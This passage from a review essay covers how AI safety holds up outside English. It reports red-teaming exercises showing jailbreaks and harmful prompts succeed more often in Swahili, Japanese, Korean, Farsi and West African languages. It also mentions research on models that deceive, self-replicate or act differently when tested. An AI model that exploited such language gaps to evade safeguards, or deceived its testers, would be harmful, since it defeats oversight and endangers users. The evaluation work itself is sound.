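ChatGPT has the best average score, but PaLM-2 has the best lowest score. Vicuna ranks second in English but looks dangerous in Bengali. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are now useful only for illustrating the method. One weakness of the method is that leaving out a language can raise a model's lowest score. Llama-2, for example, has no score in Arabic or Bengali, which were Vicuna's worst languages apart from Hindi. A hospital in Dhaka would want the Bengali score itself rather than the average or the lowest score.

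Yong and colleagues' other recommendations follow from the causes of failure. They ask developers to test models in languages the models can handle even if nobody trained them for those languages, and to warn users where there has been no safety training. They want tests to include the mixed and informal writing that people use. For training data, they propose a version of constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. Linguists and anthropologists would help write principles for each culture, and native speakers would check the results. They also ask the ACL to publish the data it already collects on which languages each paper studies, and ask its conferences to set up special tracks and shared tasks on multilingual safety.

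### The joint test by government institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has run a joint test on the same question. Offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. The test covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) first described the exercise in February 2025, so the results are older than the date on Vij and colleagues' report suggests. Japan AISI, the Japanese institute, lists it as the network's second joint exercise. The third tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

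Singapore's institute sent each prompt to two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The set contained 699 prompts: 251 jailbreak attempts, 148 prompts about private information, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless, to check that the models still answered them. A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Staff at the institutes then judged each reply again, and their verdict counted where they disagreed with the model.

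Vij and colleagues tested two models. One, which they leave unnamed, gave acceptable replies 85.1 per cent of the time on average, and the other 73.7 per cent. In every language, both models stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of their English results. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of these prompts. Japanese and Korean have plenty of digital text, so a lack of data cannot fully explain these results. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category. A Kenyan ministry choosing between them might therefore gain more from picking the better model than from trying to close the gap between Swahili and English. On privacy, both models did better in at least one other language than in English, by up to about 8 points for one model and 14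 for the other.

The Canadian staff found no significant difference between Cantonese and English in the rate of unacceptable replies. Of 496 Farsi cases, they found only 21 in which the English reply was acceptable and the Farsi one was not. But they had not translated the jailbreak prompts into either language, so both comparisons exclude the category in which safeguards outside English were weakest. One model also answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42 per cent entirely in Mandarin, so its Cantonese score mostly reflects replies in other languages.

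The exercise also tested the AI judge, a tool many researchers use because native-speaking graders are scarce and slow. The judge disagreed with the human graders in 18.9 per cent of Japanese cases, 15.0 per cent of Telugu cases and 10.6 per cent of Mandarin cases. These disagreement rates are about as large as the gaps between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. A study that relied on the AI judge alone could report a gap that did not exist or miss a real one.

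The Farsi results suggest how this happens. A flat refusal can seem rude in Farsi, so the models often gave reasons before declining, or suggested a lawful alternative without saying no. The judge usually missed a refusal unless it came at the start of the reply. It also reached different verdicts on the same ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition, depending on whether the hero had a Western or an Afghan name.

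Human graders had difficulties too. They disagreed with the AI judge most often over replies that opened with a warning and then helped anyway, which the judge often accepted. The guidelines did not always settle such cases well. The Cantonese grader accepted one of these replies because the guidelines required it, but recorded doubts about the guidelines. A single person graded all the Farsi replies, and the published results come from one run in each language. Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative, and differences of a few points between languages should not carry much weight.

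### Harms that only local people recognise

Translated prompts about murder and money laundering reveal little about local harms. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, designed an exercise to look for such harms. In late 2024, IMDA and the auditing firm Humane Intelligence brought together participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries, and more than 300 people from seven countries joined a separate online round. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, the participants tested AI Singapore's SEA-LION, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Cohere's Aya 23 and Meta's Llama 3.1 for cultural stereotypes in answers to everyday requests, both in English and in their own regional languages.

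IMDA drew up its list of harms with the participants, who helped to identify the three main bias concerns in each of the nine countries at workshops before the event. This work built on earlier research into how to define bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* recommends consulting people in a country before deciding what counts as harmful there. Analysts used statistical tools to sort the English replies and read the regional-language replies by hand, with help from the participants.

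Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* reports that the models gave racially and culturally offensive answers in English and in eight Asian languages, including Hindi, Chinese and Malay. The results show that these failures occur, but not how often an ordinary user would meet them, because the testers set out to find failures. The results also cannot be used to rank the models' behaviour in Malay against their behaviour in Hindi, because each country had its own concerns and its own threshold for harm. The joint test used common prompts, which made languages easier to compare, but it covered fewer local harms.

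Banerjee and colleagues describe a larger test set on cultural harm, covering 11 cultures and 11 subjects, such as migration, religion and corruption. Small and medium-sized models that looked safe on standard measures of toxicity still gave replies that local annotators judged insensitive or harmful. Further training on the annotators' preferences reduced these replies "substantially", though the synthesis gives no figure.

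*Amplifying Global Voices* (Rashid, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda. The researchers worked with 213 local experts, including health workers and teachers, to write 10,044 queries in seven languages. They used the queries to build a classifier, a program that flags unsafe requests, from Google's Gemma model. Its accuracy in detecting culturally unsafe queries rose from 32 to 75 per cent. This is a large gain from an amount of data that a university consortium could collect, although the classifier was still wrong about a quarter of the time. The training and test queries also came from the same project, so queries written by other people in these countries would be a harder test.

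### Whether the gap is closing

Several measurements from 2026 still show a gap in refusals between English and other languages. *LSR* (2026) sent matched harmful prompts to models in English and in four West African languages. The models refused about 90 per cent of the prompts in English and between 35 and 55 per cent in the other languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) measures the same kind of gap between English and Somali in models that anyone can download. It used an AI judge, and a native speaker checked a sample of the judge's verdicts.

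Singapore's 2026 exercise shifted its focus from stereotypes to leaks of private data from AI applications, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part. Agency officials told GovInsider, in *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, that safeguards that appear robust in English can still fail in the region's languages.

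Newer models have almost closed the gap between languages in how often they decline to answer ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models in nine languages, with 400 questions in each. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, declined 2 per cent of the questions in Zulu, 1.5 per cent in Swahili and almost none in most other languages. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06 per cent overall, or about 2 questions in 3,600, and Gemini 3 Flash declined none. These figures do not show whether the answers are right, or whether the same models would refuse a harmful request in Zulu, since a model that never refused anything would also score perfectly.

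The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up, says in its preliminary report that performance gaps between dominant and underrepresented languages are "not narrowing". It cites two surveys of bias research and a research agenda for this claim, but none of them tracks refusals over time. Establishing a trend would require testing successive generations of models with the same prompts in the same languages and having people grade the replies. The 2026 studies show that the gap persisted in the models they tested, but they use different prompts and languages from the earlier studies, so they cannot show whether it has grown or shrunk. They also cannot cover the flagship models released after August 2026.

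Researchers also disagree about how hard the gap would be to close. *LSR* attributes it to the way safety training spreads across languages and argues that developers cannot patch it one prompt at a time. Banerjee and colleagues are more hopeful. In another study, which used 3,150 harmful and borderline prompts, their group adjusted only the parts of a model most responsible for harmful output in each language, roughly 3 per cent of its parameters. Safety improved in all ten languages tested, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and the model kept its general abilities. This result is compatible with *LSR*'s argument, since the repair changes the model itself and treats each language separately. Correcting a model only in English is less promising. When the same group edited facts this way, the changes often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. This suggests that a developer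 who corrects dangerous medical advice in English may leave it in place for Tamil speakers.

### Mistranslation, and the difference between a failed test and an injury

The UN panel's most alarming examples come from machine translation into or out of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Software translated intravenous "antibiotics" as "insecticides", smallpox as syphilis, and gonorrhoea as diabetes. The panel takes these cases from a 2025 study by Nigatu and colleagues on whether machine translation is usable in health care. The panel says such errors can be life-threatening, but it does not describe an injured patient.

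*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) gives similar examples, also from test sentences, which Google's Gemini translated from Nigerian Fulfulde into English. A question about shortness of breath became "Is it okay if your breath runs out?", and a neutral sentence about ways of measuring mortality became a claim that people were using tricks to inflate the death toll. Gemini was still much better than the weakest systems in the study, which were unusable, and it often simplified medical terms without getting them wrong.

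A mistranslation can injure somebody only if a clinic uses the software, nobody notices the error, and the patient or the nurse acts on it. There is good evidence for the first condition. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) reports that clinicians and patients often communicate through machine translation, and cites studies of potentially harmful errors in emergency discharge instructions and children's care. It also describes how clinicians guard against errors by translating a sentence back into the original language or watching whether the patient seems to understand. A nurse would probably question "insecticides", but "diabetes" is a plausible diagnosis and might go unnoticed. A test's error rate doesn't measure how many mistakes people catch, and the invented clinic example showed how much the harm depends on that number.

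Professional interpreters are scarce, so the alternative to a flawed machine translation may be gestures or a relative's guess. A clinic would therefore need to know whether patients do better with the software than without it, and a list of mistranslated sentences can't show that. The UN panel reports that AI has brought measurable benefits in health care where translation was reliable and clinics could follow up with patients.

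A failed refusal also usually has to meet several conditions before it causes harm. The reply has to be accurate enough to use, and Vij and colleagues found more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili than in better-resourced languages. Someone then has to act on the reply, and it has to give them something they could not easily find elsewhere. Many failed refusals are therefore less serious than the percentages suggest. However, a safeguard that fails in Somali can also lead to harm for people who do not speak Somali. Local harms such as slurs are much more direct, because the offensive reply itself can hurt the person who reads it.

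The lack of documented injuries is weak reassurance. The European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of AI incidents, but a wrong diagnosis in a rural Tigrinya-speaking clinic seems unlikely to reach regulators or those databases. The UN panel therefore concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes settings unless somebody has adapted, constrained and tested them for the local language and culture.

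## Translating the terms and the reasons

Mistakes in translating a research field's vocabulary are harder to notice than the word "insecticides" on a prescription, because a term can match its dictionary equivalent and still lead readers to study a different problem. The best-documented cases are in Chinese. The last column of the table is inferred from the ordinary meaning of the words, not taken from a survey.

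| English term | Chinese term | Literal sense | Question in English | Question a Chinese reader may hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 有效利他主义 | Effective doctrine of benefiting others | How can a given sum do the most good? | How much should I give up for others? |
| Existential risk | 生存危机 | Survival crisis | How likely is humanity to lose its long-run prospects? | Are we about to die out? |
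| AI safety | 人工智能安全 | AI safety or security | Could the system cause unintended harm? | Is the system secure and under control? |
| Transformative AI | 前沿人工智能 | Frontier AI | What happens if AI remakes society? | What can the best current models do? |

### Effective altruism and existential risk in Chinese

The first two examples come from Benjamin Todd's *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018). Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. He spoke only basic Chinese, but had lived in China for almost a year and had been researching how effective altruism might develop there.

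He saw three problems with 有效利他主义, the first Chinese name for effective altruism. Its word for altruism implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, the name sounded foreign, and it sounded like a political ideology, which the government might not welcome. The ending 主义 also appears in the Chinese words for socialism and capitalism. "Altruism" ends in "-ism" in English too, but English readers seldom have to consider whether a government will see it as a rival ideology.

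Todd objected to 生存危机 because it looks very like 生化危机, the Chinese title of the *Resident Evil* zombie games, and so lacks credibility. The term is also slightly inaccurate. A crisis (危机) is usually already under way, while a risk may never happen. 生存 means survival, so the phrase covers extinction but leaves out a future in which people survive and permanently lose their prospects. A researcher who started from the Chinese term would have no obvious reason to study gradual disempowerment, in which nobody has to die. Replacing 危机 with 风险, the ordinary word for risk, would remove the resemblance to the game's title and the sense of emergency, but the phrase would still be only about survival.

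Book titles can change more freely, because the reader has the rest of the book for context. gpcn, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, lists two Chinese translations. *The Precipice*, on existential risk, became 危崖, "dangerous cliff", which keeps the image. *Human Compatible*, on keeping AI under human control, became AI新生, roughly "AI's new life", which drops the idea that AI should be compatible with humans.

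### One word for safety and security

The Chinese for "AI safety" causes more trouble, because 安全 means both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project, notes that the same word appears in the Chinese for "national security" and "cybersecurity". Speakers at an international AI safety summit clearly mean safety, but within China the word has both senses. Policy thinkers there had worked on AI security for years, and one government think tank published a framework for it in 2018.

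This affects what people test. CSET's *Translation Snapshot*, from a Georgetown University research centre, covers Chinese national standards for generative AI as of December 2025, which it calls "safety- and security-related". It concludes that the standards reflect leaders' worries about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. A model might therefore pass a test of 安全 because it avoids forbidden political topics, and a foreign reader told that it had "passed its safety test" might assume that somebody had checked it for deception or for help with weapons. Translation into Chinese also loses information. When the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025, it signalled a change of emphasis that a Chinese translator can't show without adding a word.

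Translators handle this in different ways. Carnegie Endowment (2025) writes of China's "AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0", while ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* uses both words, separated by a slash. The slash is ugly, but it shows readers that both meanings are possible. A better translation won't settle everything, though. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that these terms are vague around the world and that China's understanding of safe AI also differs fundamentally from the Western one.

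Even word order can matter. In 2025 China presented a network of research institutions as its counterpart to the safety institutes. DigiChina notes that the network's English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, while its Chinese name translates as the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", with development before safety.

Survey researchers face the same difficulty. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities about AI risk. They could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used the Chinese for "frontier AI", which they thought conveyed a similar meaning. But transformative AI means AI that changes society profoundly, which may not exist yet, whereas frontier AI means the most advanced AI at any given time. The substitution probably had little effect on the results, since most of the questions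 referred only to "AI". Corvino and Li also cite a Beijing survey in which 76 per cent of respondents thought "strong AI" (强人工智能) achievable. That survey used the term for human-level AI, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence together, so the figure doesn't show which of these respondents thought achievable.

### Japanese and Arabic choices

Japanese uses the characters 安全 too, but it can also spell out a foreign word by sound. The director of Japan's AI Safety Institute does both in the title of a presentation, *世界のAI安全性の動きとAIセーフティーインスティテュートについて* (roughly, "Global developments in AI safety and the AI Safety Institute"; Murakami, 2025). The title uses 安全性 for safety in general and セーフティー, the English word "safety" in Japanese script, in the institute's name. A borrowed word brings fewer old associations, but somebody has to explain it. AISI Japan's *Activity Map on AI Safety*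 acknowledges that AI terms should each have one clear definition and currently do not.

Arabic translators of effective altruism faced Todd's problem with self-sacrifice. A common Arabic word for altruism, إيثار, means putting others before oneself. *Introducing EA in Arabic* (2024) announced a project that called the movement الإحسان الفعال, using a word for doing good or doing something well. The announcement gives no reason for the choice. The new word doesn't imply sacrifice, but it has a long history in Islamic ethics, so a reader could reasonably expect the project to be religious, although the organisers say it is not.

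The Arabic team translated about 647,000 words in six months. Software can now work even faster. In *Translating Everything with LLMs*, someone fluent in Dutch describes using a language model to translate a long essay on AI risk into 17 languages, and calls trusting the results "a big leap of faith". Terms are still the hard part. Liu, Ouzzani and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Global AI Inclusivity*, used human experts to help translate 5,000 AI terms into five languages because machine translation still handled them poorly. Such a glossary helps translators stay consistent, but they still have to decide whether their word for "altruism" should imply sacrifice.

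### Todd's case for waiting

Todd concluded from the Chinese examples that most efforts to translate effective altruism should wait, and should wait longest where the language, culture and politics differed most. He gave four reasons:

1. **First impressions lock in.** Websites and press articles stay around for years. Many people still thought that 80,000 Hours mainly advised taking a well-paid job in order to donate, although it had often said otherwise. In China, a bad start could also bring censorship.
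2. **The ideas are hard to translate.** The difficulty extends to examples. Western introductions dwell on donations to charities in Africa, but few Chinese donors give abroad, and the government has prohibited foreign non-profits from raising money in China.
3. **The English texts were out of date.** *Doing Good Better*, a popular introduction by the philosopher William MacAskill, concentrated on charity and global health, while Todd and his colleagues had come to think catastrophic risks more urgent.
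4. **Mass outreach works poorly for complex ideas.** Todd treated impact as effort multiplied by effectiveness. Somebody who gives 20 per cent of their income instead of 2, and gives it ten times as effectively, does 100 times as much good, so a few committed people can outweigh hundreds who have merely heard of the idea.

Todd proposed starting with a few people who knew both the local culture and effective altruism, and letting them recruit through personal contact. They would begin writing materials once they had a community of about 100 people, and would test the drafts on people they knew before publishing widely. The result would be a local movement inspired by effective altruism, with its own texts. Todd asked what MacAskill would have written if he had been Chinese, and suggested quoting Mozi, who taught "universal concern" (兼愛) in around 400 BC, instead of the Australian philosopher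 Peter Singer.

David Moss replied to the post that most of this was an argument against mass publicity and did not apply to translation for small groups. He added that anyone worried about distortion should prefer a faithful translation to a movement that local people invent for themselves. Todd accepted that he had combined the two issues, but said that in practice people who translate a text also publish it widely. Moss's point about distortion seems to deserve more weight than Todd gave it, because a newly written text has no original to check it against.

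The best evidence for lock-in came from Jonas Vollmer, who had led the movement's early work in Germany and Switzerland. He wrote that the public there still equated effective altruism with donating, and that journalists kept quoting Singer's views on infanticide. This supports the claim that first impressions last, but it doesn't show that translation caused them, since English speakers had formed the same impression about donating from the originals. The choice of which texts to translate may have contributed more, because German readers had the introductory books while much of the advanced material existed only in English.

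A Czech organiser replied that waiting has drawbacks too, because capable people who are told to wait find other things to do. He added that attending a conference in Oxford to build the right contacts would have cost more than a month's disposable income from an academic job, and that people in new countries might improve the ideas and pass them back. Todd answered that the Czech group already had members who knew the English material well, so it had partly followed his advice. A Chinese national living in the West broadly agreed with Todd but warned that recruiting through personal contact could be risky in China. About ten years earlier, missionary friends had told this commenter that police there closely monitored their activities. If that is still true, personal recruitment could attract more official attention than a translated book.

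Todd later became more favourable to expansion. He thought he might have been too negative about smaller, culturally closer countries, and wished he had stressed the importance of new languages. He still wanted to start with a capable native-language team and then invest heavily, and he praised the Tianxia Fellowship in China as an example. Funders also moved towards expansion. According to *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*, the American funder Open Philanthropy made around 40 grants for part-time translation, worth about $950,000, and in November 2023 began to seek full-time translators instead. 80,000 Hours' *Translations of our content* lists Spanish chapters from the 2017 edition of its career guide, so Todd's worry about old texts still applies.

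### Whether altruism is the right appeal

A reader can understand every term and still see no reason to act. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, Lao Mein (2023), a pseudonymous author writing from China on the forum LessWrong, said that five years of field-building by Chinese effective altruists had produced no field. Lao Mein blamed this mainly on a shortage of people who could deal with both Western effective altruists and Chinese technical researchers, but argued that appeals to altruism were bound to fail with most people in China anyway, because people there regard volunteering and charity as naive.

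Lao Mein's account of conversations with colleagues is more useful than the generalisations. The colleagues usually didn't deny or minimise the risks of AI when Lao Mein raised them. They found the problem interesting, said they might change jobs if a company paid well to solve it, and went back to work. Lao Mein therefore wanted funders to pay for technical research, at perhaps $50,000 to $100,000 a year for somebody with a PhD. Lao Mein argued that high salaries would give the subject prestige, and that ten graduates doing technical work in Shanghai would build the field faster than ten expatriates making speeches in Beijing. The sequel, *AI Safety in China*, guessed that only 10 to 20 people in the country had jobs in AI safety.

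One reader objected that the post offered "~0 evidence", for example from Chinese newspapers. Another, who had not lived in China since 2015, wrote that the country was large and diverse and that many young people there wanted to do good. This reader had recently discussed AI safety in a Chinese magazine interview that drew more than 100,000 views and only positive comments. A third pointed to the Confucian ideal of worrying before everyone else does, and to Lei Feng, the soldier whom the Communist Party holds up as a model of selflessness. Lao Mein replied that parents and teachers privately treat such lessons as play-acting. Other commenters suggested different explanations, including families' memories of being cheated by people who claimed to be altruistic. One thought the language barrier explained nearly everything.

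The post is one person's testimony, and it contains a counterexample, since the founder of the only technical alignment group Lao Mein could name was paying for everything himself. The estimate of 10 to 20 jobs also depends on a narrow definition. ETO used a much broader one and counted thousands of safety papers from China. The field has grown as well. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes recent Chinese papers on self-replication, deception and models that behave differently when tested as close counterparts of Western work.

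Concern was more mixed in Corvino and Li's survey. About 17 per cent of the students agreed that AI could threaten the human race, and 64 per cent disagreed. They ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction, as Americans had in an earlier poll. Yet when the students chose the most worrying risk from AI itself, more picked existential risk than any other except surveillance. These were elite students who gave their WeChat IDs to be paid, so they may have answered cautiously.

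None of this measures whether altruistic appeals fail. An experiment could show students two advertisements for the same safety job, one about protecting humanity and the other about salary and prestige, and compare the number of applicants. It would also need an American group, because one commenter suspected that Americans say they care about the world but choose jobs in much the same way as Lao Mein's colleagues.

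### What a translator should keep fixed

Lao Mein's colleagues accepted the claim about risk without accepting the altruism, so a translator can treat the two separately. The causal claim has to stay the same. A translator might put it this way: developers train a system towards a goal that differs from what people want, the system becomes capable enough that people can't correct it, and great harm may follow. A translation that makes the harm certain changes the claim. A translator can check for such changes by asking readers of both versions what evidence would count against the claim. If their answers differ, the translation has altered the research question.

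A commenter on Lao Mein's post recast arguments about AI as Chinese party slogans, and their meaning easily changed. "We do not know how to build an AI that knows human values" became a statement about AI "with Chinese characteristics", which replaces human values with national ones. Another slogan placed unaligned AI among the "hostile forces", which suggests an enemy with intentions, though the original argument requires only a badly specified goal. Another reader worried that officials would picture AI as a powerful new nation and choose their policies accordingly. Lao Mein advised foreigners not to try slogans at all.

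Examples can change as long as they support the same inference. The English essay *What is effective altruism?* compares the roughly $8 billion a year that the United States spends on preventing pandemics with about $280 billion on counterterrorism. A Kenyan edition could use Kenya's budget, but only if the Kenyan figures also show that pandemic prevention is neglected. The people presented as authorities can change too. When a reader pointed out that the Arabic website's page of leading figures seemed to show only white Americans and Europeans, its organiser agreed that it might be wise to remove the page.

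Local people are better placed than outside specialists to make these choices. In *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) distinguish translation from "vernacularization". In translation, specialists map concepts from one system to another, while in vernacularization a community takes up an outside principle and reworks it for its own use. They borrow the idea from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's work on human rights. Their main example is education, where people accept more surveillance by teachers than by authorities elsewhere, so a general list of privacy harms needs reworking before a school can use it. A community that reworks a list of harms can still get a causal mechanism wrong, so someone who knows the technical argument should check that part.

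The motive may change as well, though this can affect which risks people study. Somebody who cares about all future generations will think extinction far worse than a disaster that kills nine people in ten, while somebody who cares mainly about their family may see little difference. They can agree about what causes a risk and still choose different projects. A researcher who joined for the salary may also leave if a company offers more for work on making models more capable. Lao Mein wrote that Chinese researchers find it repugnant when safety organisations hire only people who will never do such work.

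## Whether adaptation requires different values

Some critics argue that AI safety needs a different moral starting point outside the West. They often combine the claim that regions differ in their circumstances, such as courts, clinics, languages and incomes, with the claim that they differ in their values, meaning what people there consider good, fair or harmful. Different circumstances justify local research even if values are the same.

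Suppose that people in two countries have exactly the same values. They agree that paying a fraudulent welfare claim does 1 unit of harm, that wrongly stopping a family's payment for a week also does 1 unit, and that stopping it for good does 10. In the first country, an appeal restores a wrongly stopped payment within a week. The second country has no appeals. An automated filter should stop a payment only if paying would do more expected harm than stopping. If q is the probability of fraud, this means

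- first country: q × 1 > (1 − q) × 1, so q must exceed 50 per cent
- second country: q × 1 > (1 − q) × 10, so q must exceed about 91 per cent.

The right setting differs greatly from place to place, even though people's values don't. A researcher has to learn whether appeals work in each place to find it, but doesn't need to ask what people there believe about justice.

Tech Policy Press's *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* starts, as Orembo does, from governance models that assume strong regulators, and offers ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African ethic of community, as the response. But a country without a strong regulator may need one whatever its people believe about community. Ubuntu might help if, for example, village meetings could hold an agency to account where courts can't, but someone would have to test that.

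### Whose values a system should follow

Some choices depend on values. Suppose a medical chatbot concludes from a woman's scans that she probably has cancer. It could tell only her, tell her family as well so that they can decide together, or let a doctor choose what to say. People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about which it should do.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, asks how to settle such disagreements for AI. He argues that the task is to find a fair way to choose principles rather than to find the true moral theory, because even someone who had found that theory could not persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building it into a powerful system would therefore impose it on people who reject it. He considers three possible ways to choose principles fairly.

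One is to look for principles that people already share, even if they hold them for different reasons. Human rights are his main candidate, because he finds justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. He concedes that rights against harm have wide support but give little guidance beyond what not to do. They would probably rule out the chatbot telling the woman's employer, but may not settle whether it should tell her sister.

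Another approach is to ask what principles for AI people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society, which the philosopher John Rawls called choosing behind a "veil of ignorance". Gabriel thinks they would want safety and probably some human control, and might insist that AI benefit the world's worst-off people most.

The third is to combine people's actual views by voting or some other rule. This can fail even when every community has a clear opinion, as in this invented case:

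| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | Patient only | Family too | Doctor decides |
| Community 2 | Family too | Doctor decides | Patient only |
| Community 3 | Doctor decides | Patient only | Family too |

Of the three communities, two prefer "patient only" to "family too", two prefer "family too" to "doctor decides", and two prefer "doctor decides" to "patient only". Whichever rule is chosen, two of the three would prefer another. Gabriel accepts that no voting rule is perfect, but thinks public discussion and a vote could still make a set of principles legitimate.

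Gabriel thinks letting each society choose its own values for AI works only up to a point, because some societies support practices that oppress people, groups with decent but different moral views still come into conflict, and a global technology may be hard to divide into national versions. He also doubts that a global consensus exists yet. He cites a review of 84 sets of AI principles that found agreement on words such as "fairness" but not on their meaning. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

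### Ubuntu and relational personhood

Ubuntu is often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Sabelo Mhlambi applied it to AI in a 2020 paper for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. In the abstract, which the Living Library carries under the title *From Rationality to Relationality*, he argues that Western thought made rationality the measure of a person, which helped to justify racist and sexist exclusions. He says these exclusions shaped the data and institutions behind AI, and that the apparent rationality of machines hides how uncritically they copy discriminatory patterns.

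Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, explains Mhlambi's view that people become persons by serving their community and can lose and regain that status. Mhlambi judges conduct by three connected standards: social progress, social harmony and human dignity. In his view, predictive policing fails these standards because it turns residents into separate data points, which weakens both the individual and the community.

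This would change what researchers measure. An ordinary audit of predictive policing compares error rates between groups, while a study based on Mhlambi's account would also examine how the system affects relations among neighbours. It would also change the pace of work. In an interview reported by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), Mhlambi said that developers who seek fairness and consensus will build AI slowly, and that this is fine. In *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, Naidoo (2026) raises a newer question about what happens to personhood based on relationships when chatbots come between people in much of daily life. A researcher could follow students who confide in a chatbot and record whether they see less of their friends, an effect that tests of whether each reply is accurate and harmless would miss.

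Still, people can worry about those students without accepting ubuntu, and Gabriel notes that the idea has important connections with the feminist ethic of care. University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) finds that writers repeatedly present ubuntu as the answer to familiar problems such as bias or privacy without showing how it changes the analysis. This omission matters in the cancer case because writers interpret ubuntu differently. Mhlambi objects to surveillance because the loss of privacy violates dignity, which seems to favour telling the woman alone. Others take ubuntu to put openness within the group above individual privacy, which favours telling the family. Tiribelli's *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023) offers a possible way to combine these views by treating autonomy as relational. A chatbot built on that idea might ask the woman whom she wants with her when she hears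 the result.

### Hindu ethics and models that communities can adjust

*Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2023) extends the decolonial argument of Mohamed and colleagues to alignment. Varshney, an engineer at IBM Research, accuses the companies behind closed models of "moral absolutism", the assumption that one's own ethics are universally correct. Communities cannot retrain these models to reflect their own values. Instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest leave open who benefits and who defines harm. The companies also require values to be written as explicit commands, which leaves out morality that people teach through stories, dance or ritual.

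Varshney's alternative draws on a distinction in Hindu thought between common duties (*sādhāraṇa-dharma*), such as telling the truth and not harming living beings, and duties that depend on a person's role and situation (*viśeṣa-dharma*). On his account, a doctor can believe in truthfulness and still rightly lie to a patient to prevent shock. A chatbot with one universal rule about honesty could not make that exception for the woman with cancer.

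Varshney's proposal has a technical core, a cheap method of retraining called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers. The developer leaves a grid W as it is and trains a small correction, the product of two thin grids B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the correction needs only 65,536, or 256 times fewer. Varshney would use such corrections in four steps:

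1. A community expresses its values in its own forms, including stories.
2. Engineers turn them into training material and train a correction for an open model.
3. A public library stores the correction, and others can revise it.
4. When a request comes in, a controller examines the situation and decides which corrections to apply.

Much of this does not exist yet. Researchers have shown a controller of this kind in earlier alignment work, but Varshney knew of none for language models. He also acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to infer values from metaphor, and that there are no benchmarks for harms specific to one context. If a controller can choose different corrections in every situation, testing the underlying model is a poor guide to what any user will receive. Gabriel also argues that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward, suits moral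 theories that maximise some good better than theories built on rights. A small correction added at the end might not be enough to install a very different ethic.

Varshney's best practical example is UlizaLlama, which Jacaranda Health made by further training Meta's Llama 2 on 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Swahili and on questions about health care and farming. The example supports the case for open models, but the training added language and local knowledge. UlizaLlama would be useful to East African mothers even if they had the same values as Meta's engineers.

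Openness also lets people remove safeguards. Varshney acknowledges this but argues, citing a 2023 policy brief, that the extra risk from open models is negligible, and he calls the argument for tighter control paternalistic. But the brief concerned the models of its time, and its assessment would need to be repeated for each more capable generation. If an attacker retrained an open model to carry out a cyberattack, the freedom to retrain it would not lessen the harm to the community attacked.

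Varshney and Gabriel disagree most clearly about human rights. Gabriel hopes these rights can provide common ground, while Varshney objects that Anthropic's written principles for Claude draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which he considers another form of moral universalism. But Varshney's own scheme includes common duties that apply universally, so the two disagree about how much should be universal and who decides.

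### Symbiosis in Japan

Yamakawa (2024), in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, starts from the possibility that people will not be able to control a superintelligence. He proposes a field called Post-Singularity Symbiosis, which would study how humanity could survive and keep as many of its values as possible after such a system had become dominant. Hiroshi Yamakawa divides the work into three areas:

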